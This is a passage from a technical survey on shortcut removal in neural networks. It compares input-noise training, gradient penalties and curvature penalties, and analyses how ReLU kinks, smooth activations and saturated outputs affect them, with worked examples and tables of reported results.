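The effect of large noise is easier to describe without a Taylor series. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, showed that a network trained on noisy inputs learns a blurred version of its target. If the training data cover the input space evenly, training pushes the network towards the convolution of the clean target with the noise density. At each point, this is an average of the target over the surrounding points, weighted by how likely the noise is to move an input from one to the other.

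For example, suppose the target jumps from 0 to 1 at s = ½. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ blurs the target into Φ((s − ½)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At s = 1, the blurred target is almost exactly 1 for σ = 0.1, 0.69 for σ = 1 and 0.57 for σ = 3. A gradient penalty at s = 0 and s = 1 would not change the jump, because the target has zero gradient at both points.

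Blurring multiplies a wave of frequency ω by e^(−ω²σ²/2), which preserves slow variation and removes fast variation. The second-order Taylor expansion replaces this factor with 1 − ω²σ²/2, which is close for slow waves but reaches −3.5 at ωσ = 3, where the true factor is 0.01. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, made the same connection through the heat kernel, the function that describes how heat spreads. They concluded that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally, and suggested that combining input noise with a smoothness penalty might help. PGD-Ex plus a gradient penalty, which did well on the half-image Decoy-MNIST, is a combination of the same general kind.

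The average response of a given network can also have an exact formula. Reed and colleagues considered one hidden layer with a linear output and used Φ in place of the usual sigmoid, which has nearly the same shape. Averaging a hidden unit Φ(w·x − θ) over the noise gives another unit of the same form, with its weights and threshold divided by

√(1 + σ²‖w‖²).

Small weights barely change, while large weights shrink to a length of about 1/σ. In a test on a network with two inputs and three hidden units at σ = 0.1, scaling the units agreed with an average over 2,000 noisy samples per grid point to within a root-mean-square error of 0.0145. Scaling took a few seconds, while averaging took about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time.

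If the noise affects only the region, ‖w_S‖ replaces ‖w‖ under the square root, but all of the unit's weights are still divided by that root. A hidden unit that uses both the core and the region therefore responds less to both. With ‖w_S‖ = 1 and σ = 3, its weights on the core shrink by a factor of 3.2. A network can avoid this shrinkage by using separate units for the core.

Smoothing also introduces a bias, because the noise can blur any real detail in the target. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) compared input noise at scales of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 on a small regression problem. The noise made the learned gradient more stable, but the bias grew with the noise scale. Training with region noise is meant to blur along the shortcut, so the bias does harm only where the region contains useful evidence or the mask covers part of the core.

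### Noise injection beyond second order

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, compared the second-order penalty with the remaining higher-order terms. They added noise with variances from 0.1 to 4 to the input and every hidden layer of networks with six layers of 256 units. Across 250 random initializations, the second-order term was larger than the estimated remainder for every batch and variance, and it stayed larger during the first 100 training steps.

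That is encouraging for the gradient penalty, since a variance of 4 is not small. But "larger than the remainder" still allows the remainder to be nearly as large as the term. The comparison also covers networks that have barely begun to learn, when wide networks are almost linear. A network that has learned a sharp response to a decoy may be much less linear around it. Camuto and colleagues also trained networks with the second-order penalty in place of the noise. On photographs of house numbers, the two test losses stayed close throughout training, but the noise variance was 0.1.

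They also found that noise favours functions made of low-frequency waves, which is consistent with the smoothing account. The second-order penalty exaggerates this preference because it grows with the square of a wave's frequency, whereas the exact variance levels off at half the wave's squared amplitude.

Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, studied noise far outside the small-noise range. They fed random numbers into a network through an extra node with trainable weights, and wrote the loss as an infinite series in the noise. For large noise, all the terms may be equally important, or the series may not converge. The networks were most robust to corrupted inputs when the injected noise was just below the level at which training collapsed to random guessing. So the greatest benefit came where the expansion is least reliable. The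 network could reduce this noise by shrinking the extra weights, which it cannot do with region noise, so the noise levels do not carry over to randomizing a region.

One kind of model has an exact penalty for large noise, but it differs from the gradient penalty. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, analysed a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer. As the number of noisy copies per example grows, training on them becomes equivalent to training on clean inputs with a weighted ridge penalty and a different activation function. The proof relies on a conjecture about high-dimensional Gaussian data, but simulations closely matched the result even when the noise was as large as the inputs. The equivalence is consistent with the exact split of the noisy squared error into the averaged output's error and the variance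 around that output. The new activation changes the model's output, and the ridge term penalizes the variation. A gradient penalty added to an unchanged network has no counterpart to the new activation.

Even the second-order analysis may miss an important effect when it drops the curvature term that multiplies the residual. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) studied this omission for noise on a network's weights and found that the dropped term significantly affected training and that regularizing it did harm. The argument for dropping the term holds only at the global minimum, where the term vanishes, and a network is away from that minimum during training. Because the paper studied noise on weights, its findings suggest but don't establish that the term also matters for noise on inputs.

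The two methods can also produce different weight updates even when their objectives are close. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared them in a theoretical model of training. Input noise of variance τ² increases the input variance by τ² in every direction, which changes the whole update, while a gradient penalty adds one separate component to the update.

Researchers still use second-order expansions for perturbations that are not small. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) applied one to impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The first-order part of the resulting penalty is largest for pixels that are already black or white and zero for mid-grey ones. This part averages to zero under Gaussian noise but not under impulse noise, because a black pixel can only become lighter. It also fails to average out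 when a region is replaced, and replacing a plaster with skin changes many pixels at once by a large amount. The derivatives at the original image predict the new output poorly for changes like these.

### Penalties on curvature

If the gradient penalty misses curvature, we can penalize curvature as well. At the top of the cosine, the second derivative is −ω², so a penalty equal to its square is positive where the gradient penalty is zero. A weight of ½σ⁴ on this penalty restores the missing part of the variance, and a weight of ¾σ⁴ restores the missing part of the squared error.

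The full Hessian is too expensive to compute for an image, so practical methods measure curvature along one direction z. They compare the gradient at two nearby points:

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h,

where ℓ is the loss and h is a step size. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) aimed to penalize the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian, as a defence against adversarial examples. Only a few eigenvalues were large, and the gradient pointed roughly along the directions of greatest curvature, so a single well-chosen direction covered much of the total.

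*Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024) used the same comparison with z set to the normalized gradient. It used a finite step instead of an exact derivative to measure curvature over a local area rather than at a point, so h explicitly sets how far the penalty extends. For the cosine, the gradient changes from 0 to −ω sin(ωh), so the comparison detects the curvature unless h is a multiple of half a wavelength. The R4 formulas of Ghitu and colleagues are curvature penalties of this kind with a search over the second point. They penalize how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example.

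The gradient is an awkward choice of direction for shortcut removal because curvature matters most at training points where the gradient on the region is zero and so has no direction. Where the gradient is close to zero, its direction may be arbitrary. Random directions within the region would avoid this problem, but each one covers only a small part of a large region.

A curvature penalty can still miss variance from higher-order terms. The function f = s⁴ has zero slope and zero second derivative at s = 0, yet its variance under noise there is 96σ⁸. Penalizing higher derivatives quickly becomes impractical because the number of components grows exponentially with the order, as Rifai and colleagues point out. A curvature penalty also doesn't correct an overestimate. For the sine at s = 0, the second derivative is zero, so the prediction stays at 9.

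### Experiments that vary the size

Heo and colleagues ran the most detailed test of perturbation size, on their half-image Decoy-MNIST. They varied κ, the largest change PGD-Ex may make to each pixel value, with and without a gradient penalty of weight λ = 1. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| κ | PGD-Ex | PGD-Ex + penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 16.5 / 15.4 | 59.5 / 40.1 |
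| 0.1 | 19.1 / 13.6 | 58.5 / 30.0 |
| 1 | 62.5 / 40.1 | 95.1 / 91.3 |
| 2 | 74.6 / 52.8 | 95.4 / 92.0 |
| 3 | 67.6 / 51.4 | 96.9 / 95.8 |
| 4 | 71.9 / 58.6 | 97.5 / 95.4 |
| 5 | 57.0 / 42.6 | 93.8 / 86.3 |

PGD-Ex with κ = 0.0001 is hardly better than ordinary training, which averages 15.1% accuracy. Accuracy rises steeply between κ = 0.1 and κ = 1 and falls at κ = 5. The exact peak is uncertain, because average accuracy is highest at κ = 2 while worst-group accuracy is highest at κ = 4, where it has a standard deviation of 13 points.

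In the right-hand column, the combined method with κ = 0.0001 is practically a gradient penalty alone, and its worst-group accuracy is 40.1%. Enlarging the perturbation to κ = 1 raises this to 91.3%. Strengthening the penalty did not produce a similar gain on this data set. In the same set of trials, the penalty alone never exceeded 36.2% worst-group accuracy at any tested λ between 5 and 1,000.

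The PGD-Ex column alone would not support that conclusion, because κ changes both how far the search reaches and how strongly gradients are penalized. For small κ, PGD-Ex adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with weight ακ, where α is the weight of the perturbed example. Reducing κ from 1 to 0.0001 therefore makes this penalty 10,000 times weaker, which could entirely explain the low accuracy at κ = 0.0001. To isolate the effect of distance, α would have to rise as κ falls so that ακ stays constant.

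The drop at κ = 5 also has several possible causes. Seven search steps may be too few for such a large box, or the harder examples may disrupt training. The pixel scale also matters because it determines how much of the pixel range a given κ covers. On a scale from 0 to 1, κ = 1 already covers every possible value. Under a common standardization of MNIST, black is about −0.42 and white about 2.82, so covering every value requires κ = 3.2. If Heo and colleagues used that standardization, accuracy fell once the box extended well beyond the pixel values of any real image.

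On the Plant data, varying the perturbation size κ from 0.03 to 5 during training hardly changed average or worst-group accuracy, with either 7 or 25 search steps. PGD-Ex's 10-point advantage over the gradient penalty in worst-group accuracy on these data is therefore unlikely to come from larger perturbations. It could instead come from the methods' different weight decay, or from the different gradients they penalize even when perturbations are small.

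Perturbation size did matter when Heo and colleagues varied it at test time. They added noise to the background of the Plant test images without changing the trained networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Noise level | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | PGD-Ex + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| 10 | 38.1 | 53.4 | 60.6 |
| 30 | 22.0 | 34.8 | 50.8 |

At the lowest level, the penalty does as well as the combined method, but at the highest it is 16 points behind. We would expect this if the penalty protects a network near its training examples and loses its effect further away. The standard deviations are below 5 points, so the gap at the highest level is probably real. But the comparison does not include PGD-Ex alone, so it can't show whether the combined method does better because of its perturbations or because it applies two constraints instead of one.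 The penalty's average accuracy at the highest level, 56.1%, is also close to guessing between two classes, so the noise may have overwhelmed the network.

The patch-removal test on ISIC makes a single large, realistic change. After Heo and colleagues painted over the patches, the PGD-Ex network scored 62.2%, close to its 65.4% on benign images that never had a patch. Its high accuracy on patched images therefore seems to have come almost entirely from the patch. The IBP-Ex network scored 81.6%, well above its 68.4% on images that never had a patch.

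The results varied too much between runs to rank the two methods with confidence. There are also no results for the gradient penalty alone or for random noise, so we cannot tell from this test whether perturbation methods handle this change better than a penalty does. It is also unclear why PGD-Ex failed. The painted-over image may have been outside the box used in training, or inside it but missed by the search.

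Pal and colleagues added actual Gaussian noise to SITAR's latent vector and varied its size. On ColorMNIST with a 90% match between colour and label, accuracy on reversed colours was about 10% without noise. It rose as the noise grew and levelled off at 65–70%, near the 75% that a model using only shape can reach.

However, SITAR performed like ordinary training when the noise was kept at its usual strength but the consistency term was switched off, so the noise alone did not produce this improvement. A rough calculation suggests this is because cross-entropy on noisy inputs still rewards using colour. The colour coordinate had a correlation of about 0.72 with the label, so it received noise with a standard deviation of about 0.72. If the two colours sit one unit either side of zero, a classifier can still identify the colour correctly 92% of the time. The noisy colour then matches the label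 in about 83% of training images, compared with the 75% available from shape. The consistency term penalizes the change in the logits directly, whether or not colour is useful.

The noise sweep has the same limitation as the one for PGD-Ex, since larger noise also makes the implied penalty stronger. A rescaled consistency loss would separate the two effects:

(λ/σ²) E[(f(c, s + ε) − f(c, s))²].

As σ goes to zero, this becomes the gradient penalty λ‖∇ₛf‖². Increasing σ with λ fixed then extends the constraint's reach without changing its strength on a linear model. If accuracy stayed the same across a wide range of σ, the gradient penalty would be an adequate substitute for noise on that data set. None of these experiments used this design.

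## What changes in piecewise-linear ReLU networks

For smooth functions, the gap between region noise and the gradient penalty comes from second and higher derivatives. In a ReLU network, those derivatives of the logits are zero at almost every input, so the penalty captures the whole effect of noise, but only while the noise stays within one linear piece. Beyond the nearest kink the slope changes, and the derivatives at the training example give no information about the new slope.

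This matters for the evidence on shortcuts, because Heo and colleagues used ReLU networks for Decoy-MNIST, Plant and ISIC.

### A single kink

Take f(s) = max(0, s − b) with b > 0 and a training example at s = 0. The function is zero on both sides of the example, so every Taylor coefficient there is zero, and an expansion of any order predicts no response to noise. But draws with ε > b do change the output. With k = b/σ, the average squared output is

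E[f(ε)²] = σ² ∫ₖ^∞ (z − k)² φ(z) dz = σ²[(1 + k²)Q(k) − kφ(k)],

where φ is the standard normal density and Q(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds k. For b = 0.5 this gives:

| σ | Taylor prediction | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.21 |

Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 divides the response by about 100 million, whereas it would divide a quantity proportional to σ² by 25. For small σ, the response shrinks roughly like e^(−b²/(2σ²)), which is faster than any power of σ. A Taylor series contains only powers of σ, so adding more terms never improves the approximation.

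The penalty can also be too strong. The first-order prediction for the output variance is σ² if the training example lies just above the kink, where the slope is 1, and 0 if it lies just below. The true variance is about 0.34σ² in both cases. The prediction becomes accurate only once σ is well below the distance to the kink, so no single noise level is small enough for every example. A network with thousands of hidden units has many kinks, and some examples will probably lie close to one.

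### A switch between two flat pieces

Two hidden units are enough to solve the running example by using the shortcut without incurring any penalty:

f(s) = 2 max(0, s − 0.25) − 2 max(0, s − 0.75).

The output is 0 up to s = 0.25, rises with slope 2 until it reaches 1 at s = 0.75, and stays at 1 after that. At s = 0 both units are inactive because their inputs are below zero. At s = 1 both are active, and their slopes of 2 and −2 cancel. The network therefore fits both labels exactly and has zero gradient at both training values, so its gradient penalty is zero for every λ.

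Adding small noise does little better. This network is flat over an interval around each training value, so with σ = 0.1 its average squared error is only 0.00005, compared with 0.0028 for the smooth function 3s² − 2s³. With σ = 0.5, the network's error rises to 0.13.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) decomposes the output of a ReLU network into the input times its gradient, plus a contribution from the biases (the constants added inside each unit) that is constant within a linear piece. In this network, the gradient part is 0 at both s = 0 and s = 1. The bias part is 0 at s = 0 and 1 at s = 1, so it accounts for the entire difference in output, and a penalty on the input gradient does not include it.

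### Why the penalty gives no signal to the biases

Write a network with one hidden layer as f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Its gradient on the region is

∇ₛf(x) = Σ aⱼwⱼ,ₛ, summed over the units that are active at x,

where wⱼ,ₛ contains the weights from the region to unit j. The biases appear nowhere in this sum. They affect it only by deciding which units are active, and a tiny change in a bias almost never changes that. The derivative of the penalty with respect to every bias is therefore zero almost everywhere. The same is true in deeper ReLU networks, where the gradient is a product of weight matrices with the inactive units removed.

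For example, suppose the network is max(0, s − b) and a training example lies at s = 1. The penalty is λ for any b below 1 and zero for any b above 1. Its gradient with respect to b is zero on both sides of that step, so the penalty can shrink the unit's weights but cannot shift the kink. The ordinary loss does shift kinks during training, but it shifts them to fit the labels, and the shortcut helps with that fit.

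In the two-unit switch, the penalty is already at its minimum, so its derivative is zero for the weights as well as the biases. A smooth network with zero input gradient at every training example would have the same problem. The missing bias signal is specific to ReLU networks and matters earlier in training, while the penalty is still positive.

How the penalty affects the biases depends on which output's gradient is penalized. Ross and colleagues penalized the gradient of summed log probabilities, which depends on the predicted probabilities and hence on the biases. Their penalty therefore affects the biases during training, but only through the model's confidence at the training example. It doesn't account for how the slope would change if a kink moved past that example.

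Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, studied the extreme case where the weights are random and fixed and only the biases learn. For networks with one hidden layer, they showed that the ordinary training signal for the biases depends on an input only through which units it activates, and that the fraction of units that switch between active and inactive during training vanishes as the network gets wider. They did not use a gradient penalty, but penalizing the input gradients of the logits in their setting would not affect gradient descent, because the penalty stays constant until a unit switches.

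Region noise does send a signal to the biases. For f(s) = max(0, s − b) with label 0 at s = 0, the derivative of the noisy squared error with respect to b is

−2σ[φ(k) − kQ(k)].

At b = 0.5, the derivative with respect to b is −0.083 for σ = 0.5, so gradient descent increases b and moves the kink away from the example. For σ = 0.1, the derivative is about −10⁻⁸, so the kink barely moves.

### Curvature concentrated at the kinks

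The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero at almost every input, but its contribution to an average over many inputs need not be zero. Suppose a unit's input is z + s, where z varies across the data with density p. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) gives the second derivative of the average output:

F(s) = E max(0, z + s), F″(s) = p(−s).

For each value of z, the output's second derivative is zero except at one point, where the output has a kink. The kink's location varies with z, so averaging over z produces a smooth curve. Mathematicians write the second derivative of max(0, z) as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at zero with area 1.

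The curvature term in Bishop's expansion therefore survives in a ReLU network when the data have a smooth density. With a single region value and a fixed core, it becomes

(σ²/2) Σⱼ p(tⱼ) Jⱼ [f(tⱼ) − m(tⱼ)],

where the kinks are at tⱼ, the slope jumps by Jⱼ at each, and m is the average label. It is small if the network predicts the average label correctly at its kinks, which is Bishop's original argument for dropping it. In the running example it is zero for a different reason. No training data lie between 0 and 1, so p is zero at both kinks of the switch.

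The same averaging affects training. Let f(s) = a·max(0, s − b). If the data have density p, the averaged penalty is the mean squared slope, which equals a² times the probability that s exceeds b. It varies smoothly with the bias b, with derivative −a²p(b). The average over n training examples is instead a step function of b, with steps of height a²/n. Automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute training gradients, returns zero for the derivative of this step function.

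This is a problem for Rifai and colleagues' proposal to put noise inside the penalty. Around s = 0 with a = 1, the average squared slope under noise is Q(b/σ). Its derivative with respect to b is −φ(b/σ)/σ, which equals −0.48 when b = σ = 0.5. But if training draws a noisy input, computes the slope there and differentiates, the derivative with respect to b is zero for every draw, so the average over any number of draws is also zero. The method can therefore only reduce the weights. Ordinary region noise avoids the problem because the output changes continuously with b, so the average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average.

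*On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) reports this error in another field. The network there represents the solution of a physical equation, and its training objective, like a gradient penalty, contains the network's first derivatives with respect to its input. Training therefore requires the second derivative of the activation function, and automatic differentiation omits its delta spikes. Computing the training gradient by finite differences, by changing the parameters slightly and measuring the change in the objective, fixed the failure on the test problem. The objective was still extremely noisy as a function of the parameters, which is what a staircase would produce. Replacing ReLU with its square, whose slope has no jumps, removed the noise.

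*Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) estimated a network's error on new data during training, and setting the second derivative to zero also made these estimates inaccurate. With ReLU, they became unstable and drifted away from the theoretical value over 50 training steps. They stayed accurate when a short curved section replaced ReLU's kink.

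*SmoothHess* (2023) measures the curvature that the ordinary Hessian misses. It averages a ReLU network over Gaussian noise to make it infinitely differentiable, then estimates the Hessian of the result from input gradients at noisy points. For the single kink at b = 0.5, this smoothed second derivative at s = 0 is 0.48 with σ = 0.5 and 0.000015 with σ = 0.1. Penalizing this estimate during training would again give the biases no signal, because the estimate consists of sampled input gradients.

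### Proposition 2 of Heo and colleagues

A zero gradient at the training examples limits what a ReLU network can do elsewhere only if its weights are small. Heo and colleagues tried to express this in a proposition about networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the gradient on the region is exactly zero at every training example, move the region of one example x by Δ, and state that

|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| = Θ((‖a‖² + ‖W‖²)‖Δ‖),

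where a contains the output weights and W the input weights. The symbol Θ denotes a rate that holds in both directions. It means that the change in the output is at most some constant times the expression in brackets, and also at least some smaller constant times it.

In their proof, they sort the hidden units into four groups: active at both inputs, inactive at both, switching on, and switching off. They write the change in the output as a sum over these groups and simplify it using the zero gradient. They then set aside a term they call constant and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the rest.

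Cauchy–Schwarz gives only an upper bound, so it cannot establish a two-sided rate. The lower bound is also false. In the two-unit switch, moving s from 0 to 0.2 changes nothing, although the weights are far from zero. A network with no weights on the region would also satisfy the assumption, yet it would never respond to the region, however large its other weights were. The proof has another gap because its "constant" term depends on which units switch, and therefore on Δ.

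The upper bound is correct, and a small change to the proof establishes it. If the gradient on the region is zero at x, the units that stay active contribute the same amount as the units that switch off would have, with the opposite sign. Substituting this in gives an exact formula:

f(x + Δ) − f(x) = Σ aⱼ|wⱼ·(x + Δ) + bⱼ|, summed over the units that switch on or off.

Each of these units contributes its output weight times the distance by which its input has passed zero. That distance is at most ‖wⱼ,ₛ‖‖Δ‖, so

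|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖a‖‖W‖‖Δ‖ ≤ ½(‖a‖² + ‖W‖²)‖Δ‖.

For the two-unit switch between s = 0 and s = 1, the formula gives 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1, which is the correct change. The two bounds are 4 and 5.

The corrected result supports using weight decay with a gradient penalty, since smaller weights limit how far the output can move between training examples. It does not show that a penalty needs weight decay, the conclusion Heo and colleagues wanted, because an upper bound cannot show that a network will respond to the region. The two-unit switch does show that a network can respond to the region.

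Their experiment on two-dimensional data is more direct evidence that this happens in practice. A three-layer network trained with the gradient penalty and no weight decay had a decision boundary that did not depend on the shortcut coordinate at any training point but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, and training with interval bounds gave a nearly straight one without weight decay. This is only one toy problem, but it shows that gradient descent can find such solutions without anyone constructing them by hand.

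### Smooth activations

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function restores the bias signal, at least near ReLU's kinks. The most common replacement is the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) describes it as a way to smooth a ReLU, because this probability rises gradually from 0 to 1, while the factor by which ReLU multiplies x jumps from 0 to 1.

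Pal and colleagues chose GELU for SITAR's classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 units, because the Hessian of a ReLU classifier is zero almost everywhere. This would remove the curvature term from their Theorem 1 and, they argued, undermine the targeting of the shortcut directions. The argument is not strong, because the theorem's gradient term already targets those directions, and the curvature term can be negative, so it does not reliably penalize anything. SITAR also never computes a Hessian, and its noise is large enough to move inputs across the kinks of a ReLU network. A better reason to choose GELU is that the theorem assumes three continuous derivatives, which ReLU lacks. Their reported ablations do not compare the two activations.

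Softplus, another smooth substitute, has an adjustable sharpness β:

softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)).

Its second derivative is never more than β/4, and it approaches ReLU as β grows. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, used it to make input gradients steadier. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and added Gaussian noise to the test images. They then measured the correlation between the gradient maps of the clean and noisy images. A value of 1 would mean that the noise left the pattern of the map unchanged. These are the results for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range:

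| Activation | Accuracy, no weight decay | Correlation, no weight decay | Accuracy, weight decay | Correlation, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.8% | 0.32 | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 85.6% | 0.34 | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 85.6% | 0.39 | 88.8% | 0.53 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.6% | 0.61 | 86.8% | 0.63 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 84.5% | 0.67 | 85.4% | 0.67 |

Mild smoothing of ReLU barely improved stability. Clear gains required β of about 1, which lowered accuracy by nearly two points when combined with weight decay. With β = 10 and no weight decay, adding a penalty on the Hessian raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.73 without lowering accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues could not use this penalty with ReLU because the computed Hessian is zero.

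These results concern faint noise and involve no shortcut. They show that the gradient at an image becomes a better guide to the gradient nearby, but they don't show that this holds for the gradient after a plaster is removed. Networks with smooth activations can also still switch sharply. A softplus network with β = 1 can exactly reproduce one with β = 10 if its first-layer weights are ten times as large and its other parameters are rescaled to match. Dombrowski and colleagues found that ordinary training did not produce such networks, but training on a strong shortcut might favor them.

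The restored bias signal is also local. For a softplus unit with its bend at b = 0.5 and an example at s = 1, the derivative of the squared slope with respect to b is −0.13 when β = 10 and about −10⁻¹⁹ when β = 100. The signal moves the bend towards the example and then past it, which leaves the network flat at that point without making it ignore s.

### Gradient penalties with and without ReLU

The best direct comparison comes from research on adversarial examples. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU (x times the sigmoid of x). After brief fine-tuning, they trained each network for 50 epochs, either with a penalty on the gradient of the loss or with adversarial training. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then under attacks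 that could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range.

| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 / 6.8 | 59.5 / 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 / 30.0 | 59.3 / 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 / 30.6 | 60.6 / 33.4 |

With a smooth activation, the gradient penalty did almost as well as adversarial training. With ReLU, the penalty ruined the network, while the choice of activation barely affected adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent on a penalty that contains it is not guaranteed to work. The missing bias signal is part of that problem, but their experiment does not separate its effect from other causes. They also used the same penalty weight for all three activations, and a weaker penalty might have suited ReLU better.

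Other evidence suggests the failure is not universal. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) used a gradient penalty to train an image generator's discriminator, which judges whether images are real. Training succeeded with ReLU, even though the penalty may jump as the parameters change. It failed with ELU, an activation whose slope is continuous but whose second derivative jumps, and succeeded with a very similar smooth function. ELU is smoother than ReLU but did worse, so smoothness alone does not seem to decide the outcome.

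Replacing ReLU with a smooth but very sharp activation may be worse than keeping ReLU. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* varied the sharpness of GELU while penalizing gradients with respect to the weights. The sharpest versions did worse than ReLU, which the paper attributes to their second derivative being large in a narrow range around zero. Few inputs fall in that range, and those that do may cause large, erratic updates. The result may not carry over to penalties on gradients with respect to the inputs.

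Smooth activations can also help perturbation methods. At s = 0 in the two-unit switch, a PGD-Ex search that starts from the unperturbed example has a gradient of exactly zero and never moves. In a softplus version, the slope is tiny but positive, and the search takes full-sized steps because it uses only the sign of the gradient. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which smooth activations improved adversarial training, apparently because they gave better gradients for constructing adversarial examples. The improvement in the ResNet-50 comparison was only one to two points.

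Many recent image models use smooth activations. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them the design norm, with GELU in common vision transformers and SiLU in EfficientNet, while ResNets still use ReLU. The shortcut benchmarks of Heo and colleagues therefore tested the gradient penalty on ReLU networks, where it did worst on ImageNet. Part of PGD-Ex's 10-point lead on Plant could come from the activation function. Repeating the comparison with GELU would show how much.

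## Saturated outputs and features whose gradients vanish

Smooth activations remove the kinks of ReLU, but outputs and hidden units can still saturate, meaning they are so close to a limit that small changes in the input barely affect them. The gradient with respect to the spurious region can then be nearly zero at a training example, even if the model depends entirely on that region. How much this weakens a gradient penalty depends on which output the penalty differentiates.

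### Four gradients of one model

In the running example, let the logit be z = a(s − ½) and the predicted probability of label 1 be p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope a measures how strongly the model depends on the shortcut. For a training example with s = 1 and label 1, the chain rule gives these gradients with respect to s:

| Output differentiated | Size of the gradient | a = 10 | a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
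| Logit z | a | 10 | 20 |
| Probability p | p(1 − p)a | 0.066 | 0.0009 |
| Cross-entropy loss | (1 − p)a | 0.067 | 0.0009 |
| log p + log(1 − p) | (2p − 1)a | 9.87 | 19.998 |

When the slope doubles, the gradients of the probability and the loss fall by a factor of more than 70. A penalty squares these gradients, so it shrinks even more. The other two gradients roughly double, as they should.

Penalizing the gradient of the probability or the loss can even make the model depend more steeply on the shortcut. The gradient of the probability grows with a only until a ≈ 3.1, when the model is 82% confident, and the gradient of the loss grows only until a ≈ 2.6, when the model is 78% confident. Beyond those points, gradient descent can reduce the penalty by increasing a.

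The same thing happens with many classes. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, showed that the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. Each weight is the predicted probability of a class, minus 1 for the correct class, so all the weights approach zero as the model becomes confident and right. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found that standard software makes this worse by rounding the correct class's weight to exactly zero when that class's logit is much larger than the others. Their fix removes the rounding, but the true weight is still tiny.

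If a lesion is obviously benign, the core features alone can push p close to 1. A penalty on the gradient of the probability then does almost nothing to reduce the network's use of the patch beside the lesion, and the network could still rely on the patch when a lesion is ambiguous.

### The sum of log-probabilities

Ross and colleagues penalized the gradient of Σₖ log pₖ, the sum of the log-probabilities over all K classes. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class j is

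1 − K·pⱼ.

With ten classes and a confident prediction, this derivative is about −9 for the predicted class and 1 for each of the others, so the penalty doesn't vanish. But it does vanish when the model gives every class the same probability, because then pⱼ = 1/K and all the derivatives are zero, however steeply the logits depend on the region. In the running example this happens at s = ½, where a change in the region changes the probability most.

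No training example has s = ½, but a network usually predicts nearly equal probabilities when training begins, so this penalty starts weak and strengthens as the network becomes confident. This may partly explain why Ross and colleagues needed a λ as large as 1,000 to make the penalty similar in size to the loss. Equal probabilities also bring the penalty to zero without removing any dependence in the logits, so a very large λ can favour a network that only guesses.

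Ross and colleagues also tried penalizing the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability alone. This gradient vanishes when the prediction is right, as the loss gradient does, yet the penalty worked about as well as the one using the sum over all classes, which was only slightly more stable. Saturation was evidently not a serious problem in those experiments, perhaps because the penalty acted from the start of training and the model's output never became steep in the shortcut feature.

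### The small-noise formula also vanishes

Bishop's penalty for cross-entropy divides the squared gradient of the probability by p(1 − p), which only partly offsets the saturation. For a sigmoid output, dp/ds = p(1 − p)·dz/ds, so the penalty per unit of noise variance becomes

½ (dp/ds)² / (p(1 − p)) = ½ p(1 − p)(dz/ds)².

This still goes to zero as p approaches 1. The logit here is a straight line in s, so the curvature terms that Bishop dropped are zero in this form and cannot explain the result. For noise with σ = 0.5 around s = 1, the formula and the exact average give:

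| Slope a | Added loss, small-noise formula | Added loss, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.87 |

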